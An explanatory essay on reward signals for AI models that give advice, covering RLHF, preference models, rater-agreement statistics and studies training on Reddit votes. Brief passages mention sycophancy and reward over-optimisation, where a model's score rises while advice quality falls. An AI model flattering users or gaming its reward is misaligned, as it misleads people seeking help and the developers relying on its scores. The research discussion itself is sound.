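# Choosing reward signals for AI models that give advice, and whether any signal can serve as ground truth

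## Reward signals, advice and the idea of ground truth

A reward signal is a score or comparison that determines which answers a language model learns to produce more often. Developers apply these signals late in training, after the model has learnt to continue text from a very large body of writing. The signals strongly influence how the finished model answers people who ask it about money, health, work or a quarrel at home. For advice, the signal can come from votes by a crowd of readers, ratings by experts, the user's immediate approval, or judgements by another AI model.

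The choice of signal matters because training relies on the score rather than on any direct measure of good advice. If readers vote up stern replies, training on their votes makes stern replies more common, whether or not sternness helped anyone. The signal should therefore be kept distinct from the target, which is what the advice is supposed to achieve for the person who asked. Researchers sometimes treat a signal as ground truth, a standard that everyone accepts as correct and against which other judgements count as right or wrong. It is hard to establish whether any of the four signals deserves that status, and the answer may differ between parts of a single request for advice.

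### How a reward changes a model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that became standard after OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Developers first train the model on examples of questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score an answer would get. Finally, they run a loop in which the first model produces one or more answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because the reward model does the scoring, nobody has to read each new answer. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the InstructGPT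 reward model and 31,000 for the loop.

The reward in this loop is usually a single number for the whole answer, so a reply that opens with a sound warning and ends with a reckless tip gets one score, with no direct indication of which sentence earned it. The episode also ends with the answer. In the standard set-up, the next question comes from a stored dataset and doesn't depend on the previous reply, so what the person does after reading the advice never affects the reward. Because the reward only approximates what the developers want, they normally add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

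### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and developers mostly collect judgements in that form. A comparison is not yet a score, though. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

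$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as A pulls ahead.

*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to test whether language models could give useful advice, includes the case of a school student who has panic attacks around dead animals. Her class has to do a dissection, and her teacher has refused her another assignment. Suppose one reply suggests a short email to the school counsellor, another suggests asking the teacher again, and 17 of 20 readers prefer the email. The best estimate of the probability that a reader prefers the email is 17/20, or 0.85, and the score gap that produces it is the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15, about 1.73. Scores of 1.73 and 0 fit the votes, and so do 101.73 and 100, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves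 the gap unchanged.

"Best estimate" here means the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed votes most probable. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, works through the same numbers for a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. That result has a probability of about 0.24 if the chance of heads is 0.85, and about 0.001 if the coin is fair. He adds that any chance of heads between roughly 0.7 and 0.95 remains fairly plausible. For the two replies, that range would put the gap between about 0.8 and 2.9, so twenty votes are much better evidence of which reply is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

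A reward model extends this to answers that nobody has compared. It takes in the text of a question and an answer and outputs a score. It is trained to minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. If the email scores 1.73 higher than the other reply, the loss is 0.16 when a reader picks the email and 1.90 when a reader picks the other reply. Training on many thousands of pairs pushes the scores to reflect whatever features of the text are correlated with being chosen.

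The compression loses some information that an adviser would care about. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". A slight preference for one phrasing then counts the same as alarm at a dangerous suggestion. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the basic model cannot represent a tie between equally good answers and combines every quality, including safety and helpfulness, into one number.

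People's choices can also break the assumptions. Someone may prefer A to B for its kindness, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Annotators also differ in what they want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences among such annotators, and that recovering it would take rankings of three or more answers. The 17 votes for the email might come from a population in which everyone leans the same way, or from one with a minority who firmly believe in talking to the teacher first. The difference would matter to a student in that minority.

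*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compared debt advice only with other debt advice, and grief advice only with other grief advice, a developer could learn very little from a score of 3 for a piece of debt advice and 2 for a piece of grief advice.

Three algorithms account for most of the training runs described below:

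- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's reward with what an additional learned model had predicted, and limits how far a single update can change the probability of that answer.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its reward compares with the group's average, which removes the need for that additional model.
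- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones, as measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

These methods can all use any of the four signals once it is converted into scores or pairs, but they cannot correct a signal that favours the wrong answers.

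### Why advice has no answer key

Rewards are simpler to define in mathematics and programming. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets the reward for such tasks to 1 if the model's output matches a known correct answer and 0 if it does not. For code, the check can consist of running tests. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by written criteria, this method works well where correct answers are known but fails for the great majority of real-world tasks, where no program can check correctness.

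As Zellers and colleagues observed, there is rarely a universally correct answer to compare advice with, only a loose goal, and many pieces of advice may be equally helpful. They took 200 situations from advice forums on Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote replies up or down, and had paid workers compare replies without knowing where each came from. The second-highest-voted human reply scored 41 per cent against the highest-voted one, where 50 would have meant a draw. That figure alone doesn't show whether the two replies were often about equally good or the votes were a loose guide to what the workers valued.

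The consequences also arrive late. The student will find out whether the email was a good idea when the counsellor replies or at the next dissection, long after the answer received its score. Her message also leaves out much of what decides the outcome, including whether the counsellor is any good, whether the teacher holds grudges, and how bad the panic attacks really are. The model and nearly everyone who might judge its reply have only the few sentences she typed.

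There may also be several good answers because people have different priorities. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested AI judges with explicit criteria and found that either of two responses could be the acceptable one, depending on the criterion. A student who mainly wants to avoid a scene should probably get a different reply from one who mainly wants the rule changed.

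Most requests for advice mix checkable facts with predictions about other people and choices about what matters to the person asking. Whether the school has a written policy on opting out of dissections, for example, is a fact, and a reply can be wrong about it.

### The four signals

The signals differ in who judges, what the judge has to go on, and when the judgement happens.

| Signal | Who judges | What the judge has to go on | When |
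|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd approval | Many readers, none of whom asked the question | The question as posted and the replies to it | After publication, as readers come across it |
| Expert rating | Someone with professional training in the matter | The question and the answer, often with a written scale | In a separate rating session |
| Immediate user preference | The person asking, or a paid annotator standing in for that person | One answer, or two side by side; the person asking also knows their own circumstances | On reading, before acting on the advice |
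| Model-generated judgement | Another AI model, called the judge | The text of the question and answers, plus instructions or a rubric (a written list of criteria) | On demand, usually in bulk |

All four normally judge the text of the answer. A crowd or an expert could in principle ask a month later how things went, but that would be a different and much more expensive measurement.

Developers collect immediate user preferences in a few ways. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply, and chat products that occasionally show a user two replies and ask which is better. An older and more controlled method is to pay annotators to hold conversations with a model and choose between its answers. Like users, annotators judge an answer by how it reads, before anyone has tried the advice. Unlike users, they have no stake in it. An annotator who plays the part of someone deep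 in debt, for example, doesn't have that debt to deal with afterwards. That distance may help. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user who needed correcting.

Hired workers' judgments somewhat resemble crowd approval. Zellers and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read a stranger's post and decide which reply would help that stranger more, with three workers per case and a majority vote. But the researchers selected the workers with a qualification exam, paid them and asked them to judge by the advice seeker's interest, whereas Reddit users volunteer their votes and can vote for any reason.

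A reward model trained on expert ratings is an imperfect copy of the expert signal, so its scores should be accepted or rejected along with the experts' ratings. A model instructed to give its own verdict, by contrast, provides a separate signal. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the same kind of training as that used with human feedback, with model-generated signals in place of human evaluations.

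Developers combine these sources in real systems, often without pointing it out. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained scored its own answers to medical questions against rubrics, which allow experts to set the standard and a model to apply it. Sources can also be combined by accident. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, the AI judges, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, deviated from the criteria they were given. The study attributes this to crowd preferences absorbed during earlier training. A developer who adds such a judge to check crowd votes may therefore be counting crowd preferences twice.

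### Useful, good enough, or true

People who defend a reward signal may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the signal is useful for training, meaning that a model trained on it gives better advice than before. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer in a preference pair is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is only better than the alternative, and a model can learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong. Even a biased signal can be useful in this sense, as long as the changes it rewards generally improve the model's current advice.

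A stronger claim is that the signal is good enough for evaluation, meaning that a developer can rely on it to decide which of two models advises better. Some errors are tolerable if they cancel out over many questions, but not if they all lean the same way. The signal must be reliable (repeated or independent judgements agree) and valid (it measures the target and not, say, politeness). It also has to come from outside the training process. Hanada explains that machine learning keeps test data separate from training data because a model might simply memorise the examples it has seen. Reward models carry the additional danger of over-optimisation, in which hard training on an imperfect signal raises the score while real quality falls. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) accordingly treats what a reward model learns from comparisons and whether a high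 reward goes with good performance as separate questions.

*TuringAdvice* shows that one can claim a signal is useful for evaluation without also claiming it is ground truth. To pass, a model had to give advice at least as helpful, in aggregate, as advice written by people. The top-voted Reddit reply served as the benchmark, but the design did not require that reply to be the right answer.

Calling a signal ground truth goes further, because any judgement that conflicts with it is then counted as wrong. The grading instructions in *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to answer truthfully, require the AI grader to treat the supplied ground truth as always correct and to score the answer by whether it matches. This is a sensible way to mark questions with known answers. Preference labels are used in the same way. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*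 (2026) describes the standard way of training AI judges, in which the reward depends on whether the judge's verdict matches a "gold preference label". A judge that reverses the verdict because it detects a danger the labeller missed gets no reward. The label serves as ground truth during training because the developers chose to treat it that way, which is not evidence that the preferred answer was better advice.

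More capable judges would not remove the difficulty. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, concludes that better perception alone does not settle whose standards a judge should follow, and the same is true of human judges. In the student's case, the school's written policy can overrule any number of votes on whether she may opt out. Whether she should write to the counsellor or try the teacher once more depends on how those two people respond and on what she can put up with, and it is hard to see how someone's verdict on first reading the reply could settle that.

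## Deciding what good advice means and testing a signal against it

Someone has to write down what the advice is for before a developer can test whether votes or ratings measure good advice. For example, an accountant might ask a model whether she should leave her job to open a bakery. The reply could be meant to make her feel supported, protect her income, or help her reach a decision she would still defend a year later, and these aims can require opposite replies.

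Asking raters to pick the "more helpful" reply leaves "helpful" undefined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although they would be answering different questions.

A workable target for the accountant might be that she knows the facts that bear on her decision, has a realistic idea of how things could go, and can choose by her own priorities. This target depends on a judgement about what advice is for, and a developer who thought a model should steer people away from financial ruin whatever they want would write a different one. An advantage of the first target is that people can check its parts separately, in different ways.

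### Facts, predictions and values

The factual part of her question includes how much notice she owes her employer, whether her contract lets her run a business on the side, and how long her savings would last. If she has £24,000 and spends £3,000 a month, her savings will last eight months, so an answer of twelve is wrong. Omissions are harder to grade, because a reply may contain only true statements and never mention that a shop lease can run for years. A grader can check statements against documents, but still has to judge which facts she needed to hear.

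The predictive part covers what would happen if she left, such as whether the bakery would cover its rent within a year. The outcome is only weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. A reply that put the chance at 30 per cent isn't wrong just because the bakery does cover its rent. Testing this requires collecting many 30 per cent forecasts and checking whether about 30 in every 100 came true. She also wants to know whether leaving would turn out better than staying, but she will see only one of the two. Studies that randomly assign people to receive advice can estimate its average effect, but can't show whether it was right for her.

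The value part is how much security she would give up to work for herself. No document or later event can make an answer to that correct. Her own settled priorities are probably the best available standard, but only if she has some. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. If she puts independence first on Monday and a steady income first on Thursday, a reply that helps her work out what she wants will probably be more useful than one that matches either answer. A reply that tells her freedom matters more than money is flawed even if no one knows her priorities.

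*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and language models curated preference data together, divided labels more simply, into non-controversial and potentially controversial. A language model labelling with human curation matched the original human labels on 87 per cent of the non-controversial cases and 77 per cent of the controversial ones. We would expect that gap if agreement is easier on questions that have a right answer. On the controversial cases, though, it isn't clear that matching the original label is a success.

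### How far raters agree

Once a developer has written down a target, they can test a candidate signal against it. Reliability is the easiest thing to test, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answer.

McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes the traditional measure, percentage agreement, as the number of agreeing scores divided by the total number of scores. If two raters sort 100 replies to people like the accountant into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and they give the same verdict on 92, their agreement is 92 per cent. The weakness is that raters who are guessing will also agree some of the time. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa to correct for this:

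$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose each rater accepts 94 of the 100 replies. They both accept 90, both reject 2 and split on the other 8, so $P_o$ is 0.92. $P_e$ is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2$, or about 0.887, so kappa is only 0.29. If each rater had accepted half of the replies and they had still agreed on 92, $P_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.84.

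Statisticians call low kappa despite high agreement a paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it becomes evident once more than about 60 per cent of cases fall into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should let a user's remembered preferences guide its answer, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199, so kappa was 0. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether answers stuck to their sources, but the version of kappa for several raters was lower than that figure suggests because 86 per cent of the answers had the same label.

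The low values can reflect real disagreement about bad replies and shouldn't be dismissed as a quirk of the formula. In the invented example, 10 replies were rejected by at least one rater, but only 2 of those by both. If the ratings are meant to catch reckless advice, that 2 out of 10 is much more informative than the 92 per cent overall agreement. With only one rejection among 200 pairs, however, there is too little data to judge, and it would be better to report the counts and collect more bad examples.

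For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

The term $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being more generous than others, and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, while the version that measures consistency leaves out $V_{\text{raters}}$. If one rater scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute ICC is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between the two values reveals a systematic difference between raters. The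 difference in strictness cancels out if a developer uses only comparisons made by the same person, but it matters if the two raters score different replies and the developer pools the scores.

The ICC also depends on which answers the raters saw. When all the answers are about equally good, $V_{\text{answers}}$ is small and the ICC is low, even if the raters are careful. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the effect with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. In simulations with the scoring error fixed at 4.72 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. A developer could therefore raise the apparent reliability of advice ratings by adding a few terrible replies.

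Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. The researcher chooses how to weigh each disagreement. Squaring the distance on a five-point scale, for example, makes a disagreement between 1 and 5 count sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which suits large annotation projects where each person rates only some of the answers. It has the same problem with lopsided categories, and for the 100 replies above it also comes to 0.29.

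*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the usual thresholds for kappa and the ICC. *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, from Statistics How To, quotes Krippendorff's own thresholds for alpha.

| Statistic | Suited to | Customary thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters sorting answers into categories | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 good, above 0.80 excellent |
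| ICC | Scores on a scale | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, most kinds of score, gaps allowed | At least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions |

These cutoffs are conventions. The medical guide also gives a different ICC scale, on which values below 0.50 are poor and only those above 0.90 are excellent, and states that there is no standard acceptable ICC value.

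### Adding raters

If single raters are unreliable, a developer can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of $1.2/1.8$, or 0.67. Five raters give 0.77 and six give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take fourteen, so the cost of hiring raters climbs quickly. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their random errors are independent. Real panels can come close to its predictions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC from 0.269 to 0.525.

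Almost any average is reliable if enough people contribute to it. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of the whole group. An ICC of 0.99 means that another group of similar people would probably produce nearly the same averages, but it doesn't show whether those averages tracked the items' actual accuracy.

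### Reliable but wrong

Reliability does put a limit on validity. In classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of test scores, each score consists of a stable part and a random error. The reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, and the correlation between a score and its own stable part is the square root of that share. Since random error is unrelated to the target, the score cannot correlate with the target more strongly than that:

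$$\text{correlation with the target} \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

A single rater with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.63 with the target, and the average of six such raters at most 0.89. These limits assume that researchers measure the target perfectly. If they measured it with one survey question a year later, with a reliability of 0.50, the highest correlation they could expect for the single rater would be $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.50}$, or 0.45. A weak correlation may therefore be due as much to the survey as to the rater.

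The limit doesn't guarantee anything in the other direction. The table below shows invented scores for six replies to the accountant, where we assume we know how good the advice is.

| Reply | Quality | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through her savings and contract, coolly advises waiting | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmly suggests selling at a weekend market first | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Very warm, with a sensible but thin list of pros and cons | 3 | 5 | 5 |
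| The same thin list, delivered harshly | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Warmly tells her to trust her passion | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Curtly tells her to resign tomorrow | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The absolute ICC for a single rater is 0.96, which is excellent on any customary scale and would allow a correlation with quality of up to 0.98. The actual correlation is exactly zero for both raters because they are consistently scoring warmth rather than quality.

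More raters with the same taste would not help. Each rating can be written as the sum of the reply's quality, a bias that the raters share, and an individual error. Averaging over $k$ raters divides the variance of the individual errors by $k$ but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If every rater adds a point for warmth and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 raters reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, but warm replies still get the extra point. The Spearman-Brown formula treats the extra point as part of the real difference between answers because it recurs from rater to rater. Comparing the two kinds of ICC won't reveal it either, since that comparison detects only biases that differ between raters.

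Inconsistency in real ratings can also skew the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent ones. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This is evidence against assuming that careless ratings cancel out, but it doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

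Repeating the question to the same rater has a similar limitation. It can identify someone who answers at random, such as the annotator in another dataset, PRISM, who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else will go undetected.

Testing validity requires changing the answer in a way that should matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, while others made the claim broader or more confident. Human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered.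 A test of stability alone would give a perfect score to a judge that returned the same verdict on every claim, even though that judge would miss every edit that mattered.

A developer could run the same test on advice. Rewording the accountant's savings calculation should not change the score, but changing eight months to eighteen should lower it. The test works best for facts. For value judgments, people would first have to agree on which edits make the reply worse.

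### Circular tests

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on AI judges, borrows several kinds of validity from the social sciences. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the target, predictive validity if it predicts relevant observable facts, and convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same thing. Convergent validity is usually the easiest to report, because a developer needs only a second signal, but the result is only as good as that signal. If crowd votes and an AI judge both favour warm replies, they will agree on the six replies above even though both are wrong.

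The term "ground truth" can hide the fact that a signal has not been shown to be correct. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), which deals with insights drawn from data visualisations, selects the AI judge whose rankings best match a consensus of four experienced annotators and calls it the "pseudo ground-truth" judge. The researchers checked that the annotators agreed with one another, but this tests whether their judgments are reliable, not whether they are correct. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, states that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct. It evaluates the models trained on the cleaned data instead, which leaves open the question of who judges those models.

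*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows both the use and the danger of checking one signal with another. The researchers took Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, and had eight reward models score each pair. They called these models "gold" because they scored highly on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For each pair, they counted how many of the eight preferred the reply that the human annotator had chosen.

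| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 37.07% |

The first two rows add up to 25.8 per cent, which is the basis for the claim that over a quarter of the dataset is unreliable. By itself, the figure only measures disagreement between two signals, and there are weak grounds for treating the committee as the standard. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could reproduce 62.4 per cent of RewardBench's labels, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The eight models' judgments are also not independent, because many of the models share training data. Yeh and colleagues' appendix lists Anthropic-HH in the training data of five of them, and another dataset, UltraFeedback, in that of six.

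The overlap with Anthropic-HH matters because models trained on those human labels should tend to agree with them. Full agreement on 37 per cent of the pairs is therefore less impressive than it looks, and unanimous disagreement on 7 per cent is more impressive. Anyone could judge some of these disagreements. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the human annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

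Yeh and colleagues also asked three new annotators to label 160 of the pairs, explain their choices, and say where both replies were good or both bad. Where the committee had unanimously rejected the original label and most of the new annotators did too, the researchers attributed 64 per cent of cases to simple mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for only 2 per cent. The main causes were different thresholds for what counted as good enough, different criteria, and requests that depended on personal taste, such as where to go in San Diego. A committee can therefore help find probable labelling mistakes, but its verdict is a much weaker reason to overrule people who want different things, as in the accountant's choice between security and independence.

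The researchers then used the committee to clean the data, flipping some labels and removing some pairs. A model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the original in 77 per cent of comparisons, but the judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A ninth reward model, also chosen from RewardBench, gave the model trained on the cleaned data an average score of 7.32, up from 5.30 for the one trained on the original. It gave 7.40 to a model trained with a cruder method, which flipped every label that fewer than half of the committee agreed with, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The cruder method's higher score is roughly what one would expect if this second test partly rewarded agreement with reward models. Neither test can show how much of the gain a person asking for advice would notice.

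## Crowd votes as a reward signal

Readers of online advice forums already vote on replies, so a developer can gather a very large number of judgements without commissioning any. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *AdvisorQA* that good advice depends partly on personal preference, and that a model trained on a few annotators' ratings would learn those annotators' preferences. On a busy forum, hundreds of people take part in the same thread, and the top-voted reply has pleased many more people than the three on a usual annotation panel.

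Reddit's questions also come from people who want help with problems they actually have, which is partly why Zellers and colleagues chose it. Earlier research had suggested that such problems differ from the ones hired workers make up. They collected 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations from ten forums. Paying workers to judge a model's replies cost $1.86 per judgement, and judging the whole collection at that price would have cost about $1.15 million. The votes were free for academics, but according to Kim and colleagues, Reddit's policy bars companies from using the material to train commercial language models.

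Supporters of votes often appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, recall Francis Galton's finding from more than a century ago that the median of a group's estimates can be more accurate than experts' estimates. Galton's crowd estimated a quantity with a true value, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Many advice questions have no such value, and forum voters can usually see how others have voted.

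*TuringAdvice* used votes only to choose the human reply that a model's advice was compared with. Zellers and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, to imitate forum replies, and workers preferred its advice to the top-voted reply in 14.5 per cent of cases. For GPT-3, which had no such training, the figure was 4 per cent. For the student with the dissection, T5 wrote as though she were asking her teacher to do the project. These figures are now out of date, but the decision not to test the models with live votes still matters. The researchers thought the ideal test would be to post a model's advice on Reddit and see how people voted. They decided against it because someone with a real problem might think a human had written the advice, follow it and come to harm.

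### From vote order to reward

Kim and colleagues went further and used the votes as the training signal. They gathered 10,350 questions, most from LifeProTips, a Reddit forum for practical tips, and set aside 1,000 for testing. On average, a question is 75 words long and has 8.9 replies, with 164 upvotes between them. The top reply gets about 71 of those upvotes and the second about 32.

Kim and colleagues give one thread as an example of votes tracking helpfulness. The poster slept through 20 minutes of their alarm until a brother woke them, and asks how to train their body to respond to it. The top reply, with 68 votes, recommends a very loud alarm clock that also shakes the mattress, or an app that waits for light sleep. A suggestion to drink plenty of water before bed has 10 votes. A reply explaining that teenagers usually grow out of the problem has 1, and one that amounts to "just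 get up" has none. It's easy to agree with the votes on the first and last replies, but they can't show whether teenagers usually grow out of the problem, which is a question for sleep research.

To learn from such rankings, the researchers used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The crowd picks its favourite from all $K$ replies, then its favourite from those that remain, and so on. If $r_k$ is the hidden score of the reply in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

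$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{r_i}}$$

Suppose three replies have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability that the first ranks highest is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.67. The probability that the second then beats the third is $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or 0.73, so the full order has a probability of 0.49. Training adjusts a small language model (1.4 billion parameters) until its scores make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

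The formula uses only the ranking by votes, so a lead of 68 to 10 counts the same as a lead of 11 to 10. Kim and colleagues preferred rankings because they considered the raw counts noisy.

They then tested how well people and models could predict the votes. Ten people, recruited through a university's online community, judged which of two replies was more helpful in 300 samples. The table shows how often each judge picked the reply with more votes.

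| Judge | First against second | First against last |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, not trained on the votes | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Vote model trained on the top 2 replies | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| Vote model trained on the top 5 replies | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Human evaluators | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Kim and colleagues take the evaluators' 67 per cent as support for the votes, because the top reply gets a similar share of the upvotes given to the leading two (71 out of 103, or 69 per cent). This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because forum readers weren't choosing between the two replies. They could vote for both or neither, and more of them may have seen the one at the top. The 83 per cent is more persuasive, because people who had no part in the forum usually agreed with its voters about which reply was much worse.

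The trained model predicts votes much less accurately than the evaluators did. It misorders the top two replies more than 40% of the time, and a language model trained on its scores inherits those mistakes. The trained model also beats GPT-4 by only 3.5 points on this comparison. If each test thread supplied one pair, the sampling error on each figure would be about three points either way, nearly as large as the lead. When comparing the first and last replies, the trained model has almost no lead over GPT-4.

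The vote model and GPT-4 seem to favour different things. Annotators looked at 300 pairs on which the two disagreed and explained why the reply with more votes was better. They cited empathy, practicality and creativity more often when the vote model had chosen that reply, and ethics, clarity and constructiveness more often when GPT-4 had. A developer who swaps one judge for the other therefore changes which qualities the advice model learns to favour, even though the two judges have similar accuracy.

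### What training on the votes changed

Kim and colleagues applied the signal to two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They first trained each to imitate the forum's replies, then tried PPO, with the vote model supplying the reward, and DPO, which trains directly on the vote order of five replies. A separate classifier scored the results for harmlessness.

The vote model scored the models as more helpful after imitation training, and higher still after further training with PPO or DPO. PPO raised the score more than DPO, but this comparison favours PPO because the same vote model had supplied its reward. The researchers therefore asked people and GPT-4 to compare the further-trained models with the imitation-only ones on 100 responses. Both found that further training had improved the models, but people rated PPO and DPO about equally, while GPT-4 clearly preferred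 DPO. PPO's larger gain on its own reward did not appear in the human ratings. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, though 100 responses are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Harmlessness fell, largely because Kim and colleagues deliberately included 1,350 threads from UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister forum whose rules permit only unsafe or unethical tips. They wanted later researchers to be able to study how to train safely on contaminated data. They also varied the share of these threads in the training set and measured the harmlessness of the Llama model, which scored 0.78 before any training on the forums (higher is safer).

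| Training | No unethical threads | 5% unethical | 10% unethical | 14% unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
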